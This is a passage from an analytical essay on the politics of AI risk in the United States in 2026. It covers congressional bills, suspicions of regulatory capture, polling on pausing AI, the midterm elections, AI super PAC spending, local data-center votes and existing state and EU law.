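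Trump's other statements suggest he wants to keep AI under his control. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and he had earlier supported kill switches for shutting down AI systems. In August his administration introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models before release, and in September he signed a voluntary accord with several AI companies. These steps are closer to what Japan did than to what Russia did at first. A leader who fears losing power to AI can try to keep the technology and put himself in charge of it.

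### What legislators fear

Members of Congress became more worried in September 2026, after Coxon's public warning about the laboratories. One House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency." Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, called it "scary stuff", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. The policy adviser Sam Silverman said that most politicians had never heard from an AI researcher before. If he is right, some had been calm because nobody had explained the danger to them.

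Proposals from members of Congress show several different fears. Sanders and Casar show the clearest fear of losing power, since their definition of superintelligence covers systems capable of dominating humans, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Amy Klobuchar's bill reflects a fear of misuse, as it deals with nuclear and biological threats that people could create with AI. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer asked for a classified briefing on frontier AI testing, cyberattacks on infrastructure and China's access to advanced chips, so he was also concerned about rivalry with China.

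Other bills would give the government more power over AI companies. The Frontier Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, also from opposite parties, want developers to keep the means to shut down their systems. A politician worried about the government losing authority could support either bill without wanting a general pause. A fear of losing power may be most likely to affect policy in this way, because officials can gain authority over AI while their country continues to develop it.

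In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) graded the public statements of everyone due to sit in the next Congress. By this rough count, 42 senators (42%) and 120 House members (about 28%) took catastrophic AI risk seriously.

An AI model did the first round of grading for these figures. Amram then checked almost all the senators himself but was less thorough with the House. The count is based on what politicians chose to say in public, not on a survey. Some may have exaggerated their fear to please voters, and others may be privately worried but see no advantage in saying so. A politician can also take a risk seriously and still oppose every bill on the subject. The count can't show how many of them fear losing their own power, since a politician would rarely give that as a reason.

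The reasons for legislators' concern would matter less if enough of them agreed on a law. Fear had made many of them want to act, but in mid-September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress on what to do, and Trump still opposed regulation. Both parties were divided. Among Republicans, Johnson opposed emergency action, while Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session on AI. Some Democrats wanted tougher safety reviews, while others agreed with Sanders that the country should ban superintelligence.

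### Do the leading companies want to shut out competitors?

On 14 September, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Many people who share his doubt suspect the leading AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. They think these companies talk about catastrophe because strict rules would keep smaller competitors out.

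The suspicion is reasonable because the cost of following a rule often doesn't depend much on a company's size. Suppose that testing and audits cost each developer $20 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it, while one with $40 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the rule even if it did nothing for safety. Similarly, in Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier model, a monopolist with political power may block a competitor's better technology, and is more likely to do so when his existing product is very profitable.

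But unlike that monopolist, the AI companies don't control the political system. Amodei asked for a slower pace on 12 September, Altman and Musk agreed within hours, and Trump dismissed the idea two days later. The leading companies may still influence the details of a law, but they couldn't get the government to restrain the industry just by asking.

The suspicion that AI companies support regulation to shut out competitors doesn't fully fit their conduct. As Bores pointed out, OpenAI has lobbied against mandatory outside audits. A company that wanted to burden smaller competitors should have welcomed audits, since it could afford them more easily. The lobbying suggests that OpenAI wants to look responsible while keeping its freedom, which is a different kind of self-interest from wanting to exclude competitors.

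Defenders of the executives can also cite the pauses, since a company that only wanted to burden its competitors would have no reason to delay its own models. Anthropic delayed its models without any guarantee that others would follow. This is fair evidence of sincerity, although a short delay could still be worthwhile if it led to a law that protected the company for years. Trump's question also didn't describe what the executives were asking for. Amodei wanted a slower pace and, later, the power to stop particular models, which wouldn't necessarily bankrupt Anthropic.

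A rule's design can show who benefits from it better than a guess about motives can. Suppose again that Anthropic is three months ahead. A law that forbids models above a fixed capability level would stop Anthropic first and give its competitor three months to catch up, while a law that makes every company wait 60 days between models would leave Anthropic's lead intact. Amodei's November plan has elements of both. The wait he proposes for self-improvement would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking. His capability thresholds would restrict the leader first, unless its larger safety team could meet the conditions sooner than anyone else.

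A legislator who suspects regulatory capture can therefore support regulation and still protect smaller companies. The Frontier Act, for example, would base its audits and assessments on a company's revenue and resources. Legislators could combine that approach with capability thresholds that apply to the leading company first. An executive who supported such a law would be risking his company's lead, which would make his fear more credible than it is now.

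## How widespread and how firm public fear is

Elected politicians have more reason to restrict AI if many voters fear it and want something that a legislature can enact. The Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in an October poll by the news agency and NORC, a research centre, 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control.

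This majority existed before the alarms of summer 2026. In a January Fox News poll, six in ten registered voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63% for 17–23 February. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives 71% for an Economist/YouGov poll in May. The Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and the executives' calls for a slower pace all came after those polls, yet the October figure is about the same as Pew's. The comparison is rough because 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while nearly everyone in the October poll picked a speed, but it should still have shown any large rise in fear.

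Answers about catastrophe have been just as steady. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reports that 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation. In September 2026, Public First asked 2,064 American adults about the risk of AI destroying humanity in a poll for Politico, and 63% called it at least a moderate risk, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). These results give little support to critics who expect fear of AI to fade quickly, or to campaigners who expect each new incident to win them many supporters. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* even finds that the share of people who say AI makes them feel worried has fallen over three years, to around four in ten.

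### Slow, regulate, pause or ban

Wanting AI to slow down doesn't commit anyone to a particular law, so it helps to compare polls that named different remedies.

Reuters/Ipsos asked 1,277 adults online whether slowing AI development would be good or bad, in a poll that ended on 20 September and was reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked whether the federal government was doing enough to regulate AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that they interviewed 2,545 adults from a probability-based panel on 9–13 October, with a margin of error of two points. Public First asked its respondents on 13–15 September to choose between pausing and continuing AI development.

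Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a poll on the strictest remedy, a temporary pause on advanced AI combined with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters.

| Question | Poll (2026) | For restraint | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI developing too fast? | AP-NORC, October | 64% | 35% |
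| Would slowing it be good or bad? | Reuters/Ipsos, September | 55% | 13% |
| Is the government doing enough to regulate it? | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | about 67% | 22% ("about the right amount") |
| Should development pause or continue? | Politico/Public First, September | 48% | 31% |
| Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence? | Data for Progress, September | 68% | 25% |

Support is lower for a pause than for regulation, as expected, but it is highest for a ban, the strictest proposal. The wording of the polls probably explains much of this. The Politico poll gave a reason for each side, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Respondents could say that AI is already advanced enough and should pause, or that work on more powerful models should continue because of the large benefits it would bring. Data for Progress described a proposal and asked whether people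 supported it, a format that tends to encourage agreement. The 20-point gap is therefore poor evidence that Americans prefer a ban to a pause.

Data for Progress published its results two weeks before Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill. According to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would create a federal department to approve advanced systems and would punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Some of the 68% might not support those provisions.

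Support for the strictest option also falls when a survey offers a middle one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults conducted on 16–18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Some people who back a pause when the alternative is full speed would presumably choose slower development if a pollster offered it.

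My best guess is that at least about half the public would choose a pause after hearing a reason to continue developing advanced AI.

### How much the sponsor matters

Some of the best-known polls come from groups that campaign for restraint. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans in September 2023. In it, 63% of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*.

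These figures for a pause or a ban are roughly 15 points above Politico's 48%. The polls differed in wording as well as sponsors. A pause "until safety is proven" includes a sensible condition for ending it, and Politico's question mentioned what people might miss out on.

Pollsters with no stake in a pause can get even higher numbers. *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (AURN News, 2025) reports a May 2025 Axios and Harris poll in which 77% of adults wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". That wording encourages agreement, since hardly anyone would want a company to get it wrong. The wording of a poll question therefore deserves at least as much suspicion as its sponsor.

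In April 2023, the month after the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause, Rethink Priorities (2023) tested how question wording affected support for a pause. YouGov had asked about a pause in several ways and found support of 58% to 61%. Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults a more neutral version and found 51% in favour and 25% against. The more neutral wording lowered support by 7 to 10 points, but supporters still outnumbered opponents by two to one.

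Rethink Priorities also warned of "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot about something they have hardly considered. Two of the 2026 polls suggest that these are common. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, so almost everyone chose. Three weeks earlier, Reuters/Ipsos had found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one, while the other half were unsure or didn't answer. If the two samples held similar views, making the undecided choose added about 18 points to "bad" and about 31 to "good". The questions weren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people with settled views are mostly negative about AI and that those without them lean positive.

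### Hacking, jobs and extinction

Fear of extinction is common, but it is well behind the others. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) gives the share of Americans who see a "high risk" of each harm:

| Harm | "High risk" |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People unable to make decisions without AI | 62% |
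| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

A third of Americans is still a lot of people to see a high risk of extinction, and about as many (34%) see a big chance of AI making everyday tasks easier. The figure is also close to the Politico poll's result, where 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and 20% saw a significant risk, 37% in total. The headline claim that most Americans think AI could wipe out humanity depends on adding the 26% who called the risk moderate.

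When people have to pick one, they worry more about jobs than about machines escaping control, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that about seven in ten respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In the AP-NORC poll, where respondents could call both very important, protecting workers and keeping AI under human control were rated about equally important. Third Way's *Proceed with caution*, a memo from a centre-left think tank, likewise finds that voters worry most about their families, finances and personal information, and less about the pace of AI development.

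This ranking supports binding regulation more than a halt, because extinction, the fear that leads most directly to a prohibition, ranks last. Campaigners against superintelligence have more than enough support to be taken seriously, but most of the public's anxiety is about other things.

The pattern extends beyond the United States. Public First asked the same questions of more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. Across these five countries and the United States, between 45% and 51% favoured a pause, and between 31% and 40% wanted to continue. Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. An average of 12% thought this almost certain, compared with 17% of Americans. All six countries are wealthy Western democracies, and the polls don't measure opinion in China.

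### Party and age

Until recently, Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed about AI. In a late-2025 survey covered in the Cobb County Courier (*Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*), 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. Overall, 58% wanted strict government regulation, with no real difference between the parties. At the end of May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly.

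By October the gap looked much wider. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said "too fast". In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In the meantime Trump had called the warnings a hoax and promised not to slow down. Republicans may have been following him, as voters often do when a party leader takes a clear position. Different firms ran these polls, so part of the change may come from their methods. A single pollster repeating one question would give better evidence.

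The change hasn't yet turned most Republicans against regulation. In the ABC poll, 54% of them said the federal government was doing too little, compared with 80% of Democrats. People answering that question may also be judging Trump's record, so the gap may exaggerate the parties' disagreement about AI itself. His own party is divided on how he handles AI, with approval at 80% among MAGA Republicans and 49% among other Republicans.

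Younger people expect more harm from AI. ABC found that 65% of adults under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and over. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and found that 42% expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next decade. That figure was 53% among people aged 18 to 29 and 32% among those 65 and over.

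Older people have often been more likely to say AI is moving too fast. In the May Economist/YouGov poll, 79% of those over 65 said so, a higher share than in any other age group, and Fox News found the same tendency in January. But in a Fox News poll a month earlier, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to support a slower pace. In the AP-NORC poll, too, people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. Which age group appears more fearful therefore depends on the question, possibly because older people dislike rapid change in general, while younger people expect to live and work with its results.

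### What arguments do to opinion

An experiment can test how an argument affects people's opinions by showing it to a random part of the sample and then asking everyone the same question. Comparing separate polls can't isolate that effect, because the polls also differ in sample, date and wording.

In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe draw concern away from present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and present harms remained the greater worry throughout. This is encouraging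 for a coalition whose members have different grievances, because talking about extinction doesn't seem to reduce public concern about the other issues. But the experiments measured only concern, which doesn't necessarily lead to support for a law.

Politicians' most common argument against a pause is rivalry with China. The AI Policy Institute put this argument to voters in five ways in 2023, and most respondents rejected it each time. TIME reported a similar result from the institute in 2024. An independent Reuters/Ipsos poll has since found that 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% thought it more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world.

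That choice is a little too easy, since few people would say they oppose responsibility. When Public First asked a harder question, almost half of Trump's voters said the United States must not fall behind other countries in AI, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly under half of all adults called competing with China highly important. The argument that the United States must stay ahead of its rivals therefore seems weak with the public as a whole but fairly strong with the voters the present administration depends on.

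### Fear without a remedy

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in public health. In Kim Witte's 1992 model, people first judge whether a threat is serious and likely to affect them. If they think it is, they consider whether anything would work against it and whether they could do it themselves, which researchers call efficacy. People act against the danger if they judge efficacy to be high, but otherwise they manage their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the warning is exaggerated.

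*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who saw a frightening message scored higher than about 61% of those who hadn't. Messages worked better when they told people what to do, and when they recommended a one-time action rather than a repeated one. The researchers found no conditions in which frightening messages reliably backfired.

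Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) were more pessimistic. They included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy, and found that threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. The two analyses differ on whether fear has any effect on its own, but both support pairing it with a remedy.

Most of this research concerns actions individuals can take, such as getting a vaccination. No individual can stop a training run, so efficacy here depends on whether people think their government can, and many don't. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports that 67% have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI and 59% have little or none in companies to develop it responsibly. In January, Fox News found that 63% lacked faith in federal regulation, a figure that has hardly changed since 2023. Two-thirds also expressed doubt in a May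 poll, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. The Future of Life Institute's respondents wanted strong safeguards, but most expected someone to build superhuman AI anyway.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he expected driverless trucks to take his job. He also mentioned the film "Terminator" and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Witte's model predicts that someone in his position is more likely to stop thinking about the subject than to organise against it.

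The polls only partly support this, because distrust of the government hasn't stopped people from asking it to act. In the Annenberg survey, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Low efficacy may weaken support later, when backing a law takes more than answering a poll question. It also gives campaigners a reason to promote a specific bill, which is easier to believe in than a general call for caution. Voters disagree about who should oversee AI, though. In a December Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress.

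### Priorities and costs

Polls that ask only about AI can't measure salience, which is how much an issue affects people's votes and actions. Respondents can call every issue important without having to choose among them, and in the AP-NORC poll most gave high importance to environmental harm and economic growth as well as to human control. Reuters/Ipsos found that 69% had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown, so people are at least paying attention. Exit polls and election results would be needed to show whether they would abandon a candidate over the issue.

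Surveys also provide little evidence of whether public support for restraint would last if it meant losing some of AI's benefits. Third Way found that voters want strong guardrails without giving up those benefits, and a law may not be able to provide both. Half of Americans already say that AI is good for them personally. In the Annenberg data, 34% of heavy users expected AI to affect the country badly, compared with 47% of light users. Fear may therefore decline as more people rely on AI, though people who like AI are also more likely to use it heavily. Third Way adds that familiarity reduces fear without reducing the demand for regulation, which suggests that support for rules would hold up better than support for a pause as use spreads.

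Few people would have to change their minds for opponents of a pause to outnumber supporters. In the Politico poll, supporters led by 48% to 31%. If 9 points moved from support to opposition after a pause had raised prices or delayed a treatment, opponents would lead by 40% to 39%, with 22% still undecided.

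## From public fear to elections and binding law

Public fear can produce a law only if voters let it affect their choice of candidate, the winners act on it, and enough of them agree on a bill that the president will sign or that can survive a veto. The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 tested the first of these steps. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and took the Senate by 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame et al., *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Donald Trump, who opposes most regulation of AI, remains president for two more years.

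### How much AI mattered to voters

Surveys of these voters seem to conflict. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% said data centers were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. But when the Republican polling firm Cygnal looked at what drove people's votes, AI came last at 1%, as Mills reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites an October New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 1% considered AI and data centers the most important issue.

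The wording explains most of the gap, since only some of these polls made voters choose among issues. Many people were thinking about AI, but it did not decide many votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* describes an exit poll in which most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area but Republicans still voted mostly for Republican candidates, so the issue had low salience for at least these voters.

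Opposition to data centers may have moved other people toward Democrats. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents of data centers preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But Trump had championed data centers, so some people may have turned against him first and data centers later, and a single survey can't show which came first.

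Several winners had campaigned for strict measures. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that Abdul El-Sayed, who won the Senate race in Michigan, wants a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency for AI. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated the governor of Texas, promised a moratorium on data centers. These results show that candidates could take such positions and win in a very good year for Democrats, but not that the positions won them votes. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes the party's voters as united against Trump but split over the issues that matter most.

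Politicians still behaved as though the issue could hurt them. Greg Abbott, the defeated Texas governor, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but before the election he announced a halt to new data-center permits. Josh Shapiro, who won another term as governor of Pennsylvania, also became more sceptical of data centers as the vote approached. Public fear can influence officials who believe it might change votes, even before anyone has shown that it does.

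### What the campaign money shows

Two networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI policy. Public First, backed by Anthropic and Amodei, wants stricter regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules that override state laws. NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two of the races still uncalled.

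Public First's success rate was 59% and Leading the Future's was 85%, but Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had hardly any record on AI. If a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance, it should expect about 43 wins even if its spending has no effect. Public First's lower rate is just as hard to interpret, because nobody knows how its candidates would have done without its help, or how many benefited from the swing to the Democrats.

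Voters may not have known that the contest was about AI. Curi found that both networks' television and digital ads largely avoided the subject, so a voter who switched sides after seeing one of these ads may have been thinking about something else.

South Carolina offers a slightly better test. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier. Other Republicans also lost unexpectedly that night, so it isn't clear that Graham's links to the industry caused her defeat.

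The networks' most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and ran for a House seat in Manhattan. In the June Democratic primary, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Despite the larger sum spent for him, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so voters could reject Bores without rejecting AI regulation.

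Legislators elsewhere may conclude that writing an AI law attracts millions of dollars in hostile advertising. That would discourage new laws even if the advertising had no effect on the election result. But attacking Bores also hurt Leading the Future. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to the group after OpenAI employees protested, and its only named Democratic donor said he wouldn't give again. Two other legislators who wrote state AI laws, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, won House seats with Public First's support.

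A network also cannot count on the candidates it backs. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that the network's donors oppose.

### Voters who wrote the rules themselves

Voters decided 41 local contests about data centers directly and chose the more restrictive side in 40. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts five full bans and 12 partial ones among the 27 measures that voters approved. In the other 13 contests, they rejected proposals that would have helped developers build. The exception was Harwood, a small town in North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement for certain developments.

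The Cato Institute warns against reading too much into this total. By its count, 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, about half the national figure, and they ranged from bans to zoning and approval rules. The Ohio figure also counts one city more than once. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that Wilmington voted on four separate zoning changes, which would account for the difference between 18 communities and 21 measures.

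The places that voted weren't typical either. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* reports that 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centers in their communities in an October poll by Ohio Northern University. Yet the 11 proposed bans in Ohio passed with an average of about 73% of the vote, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. Opponents probably got measures onto the ballot where they were strongest, and they may have been more eager to vote. Opposition is common across the country, but less so than 40 wins out of 41 would suggest.

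Still, fear and anger led to binding law in these places. Neighbours of a data center live with the noise and see the electricity bills, so they have a strong reason to organise. The question on the ballot is simple, and they know which officials to blame. Voters in Piqua, Ohio, approved a ban and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a data center for Meta.

National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* notes that several of the resulting rules apply only above a threshold, typically 25 megawatts of power, or for a limited period such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. In Ohio, which has more than 200 data centers planned or under construction, projects with permits will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

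### What binds frontier developers

No American law in force sets a level of capability at which a developer must stop. The main measures differ in legal force and in what they demand:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Asks for promises |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Not law | Would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |
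| FRONTIER Act | Not law | Would require audits and incident reports, and allow officials to suspend dangerous work |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Requires disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Requires disclosure |
| EU AI Act | In force, in stages | Requires risk assessment and disclosure, and allows officials to restrict sales |

Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Under the accord, companies are expected to run their own safeguards, accept outside audits and give their boards oversight. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) explains that the accord relies on corporate commitments and creates no regulator with legal powers. Franzen cites a Semafor report that Mark Zuckerberg started the discussions and circulated language that ended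 up in the accord. The accord is therefore better evidence of what the companies would accept than of what public pressure could force on them. Its audits could still be useful if they uncover a danger, but no official can punish a company for ignoring the findings.

The Sanders-Casar bill is at the other extreme. It would pause advanced AI until the new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, after which developers would need a federal charter. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* reports that a company that broke the ban could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology for destruction. The bill would also forbid AI systems from building better AI systems. Casar said it would not take ChatGPT away from the public.

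The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the government staffed the department. A president who opposed the law could prolong the pause by failing to hire anyone, while one who wanted to end it could appoint people who would write weak rules. The permanent ban would remain either way, but officials would have to decide which systems it covered.

The sponsors have already changed part of the definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some existing models might have met that test. The version they introduced later that month covers AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New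 Federal Agency*.

The sponsors said the bill should be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Democrats have now won both, but Congress hasn't passed the bill. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The state laws are much milder. California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. These laws can reveal that a company has broken its own safety policy, which voluntary promises often can't. But a company that writes a weak policy and follows it faces little risk of a penalty. The penalties are also small for companies of this size.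 California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion.

European officials have more power. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for the same company. It can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. An American company could keep a model out of Europe and continue developing it at home, so the law restrains sales more than development. Even so, the threat of losing such a large market gives a company a much stronger reason to comply than California's fine does.

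### Congress since the election

The United States still had no comprehensive AI law a month after the vote, as Keith notes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The new Congress doesn't sit until January, so it is too soon to conclude that the election achieved nothing. Early signs suggest that Congress will start with something closer to the FRONTIER Act than to a ban.

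Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic author, is making it stricter. The original version applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it would stop states from adding their own rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November she released a summary of a new version that would preserve state laws that give more protection, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits of AI systems that help build new models.

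Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. That could satisfy more Democrats but make the bill harder to pass. With 56 seats, Senate Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican members of the House to override him. Amram counts 42 senators who take catastrophic AI risk seriously, and their votes alone would leave a bill 18 short of 60.

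Supporters also disagree about who should be in charge. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly to incidents.

At the start of December, the measure closest to passing was a proposal to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Leaders of both parties in the House supported it after a scandal involving the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. On 16 November, the Commerce Department had issued an interim rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in data centres abroad. Both steps would hinder Chinese developers without restricting American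 ones. Fear of a rival had led to binding federal action within two weeks of the election, whereas fear of AI itself had led only to a caucus and some draft bills.

States may act sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments, and some Republicans want rules too. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to bring back a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. On 22 November the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, asked Congress to leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children. The governors would leave national and international risks to the federal government, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. That division would protect state rules on chatbots better than state rules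 on frontier AI.

### Why a popular law can fail

Most people who favour an AI law would gain a little safety from it and have many other concerns. A company that expects the law to cost it billions will pay people to fight it full-time. A small, organised group can therefore defeat a majority that supports the law only weakly.

In a hypothetical House district of 300,000 voters, 65% favour an AI law and 25% oppose it. If 1% of the people on each side would change their vote over the issue, the law's supporters have an advantage of 1,200 votes. An industry advertising campaign that moved 1% of the whole electorate would move 3,000 votes, so the legislator has more to fear from the industry. Raising support to 75% and cutting opposition to 15% would increase the supporters' advantage only to 1,800. But if 5% of each side voted on the issue, their advantage would be 6,000 even without any new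 supporters. The example shows why campaigners may gain more by making existing supporters care enough to vote on the issue than by persuading new ones.

The AI industry doesn't need to win many elections to stop a law, even though its money looks less frightening after the midterms. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Both were judging only how well the money wins elections.

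A bill normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, so its opponents can stop it at any one of these stages. Forty-one senators can usually block a bill, and Republicans will have 44. After the vote, a spokesman for Leading the Future said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Access to a few members in safe seats can therefore help the industry more than its election record suggests.

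Organised opposition to AI laws doesn't always succeed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, a defeat for the industry. In 2026 the governor of Connecticut signed a broad AI law after a technology trade group had asked him to veto it. Colorado, however, replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 after the AI company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's complaint that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

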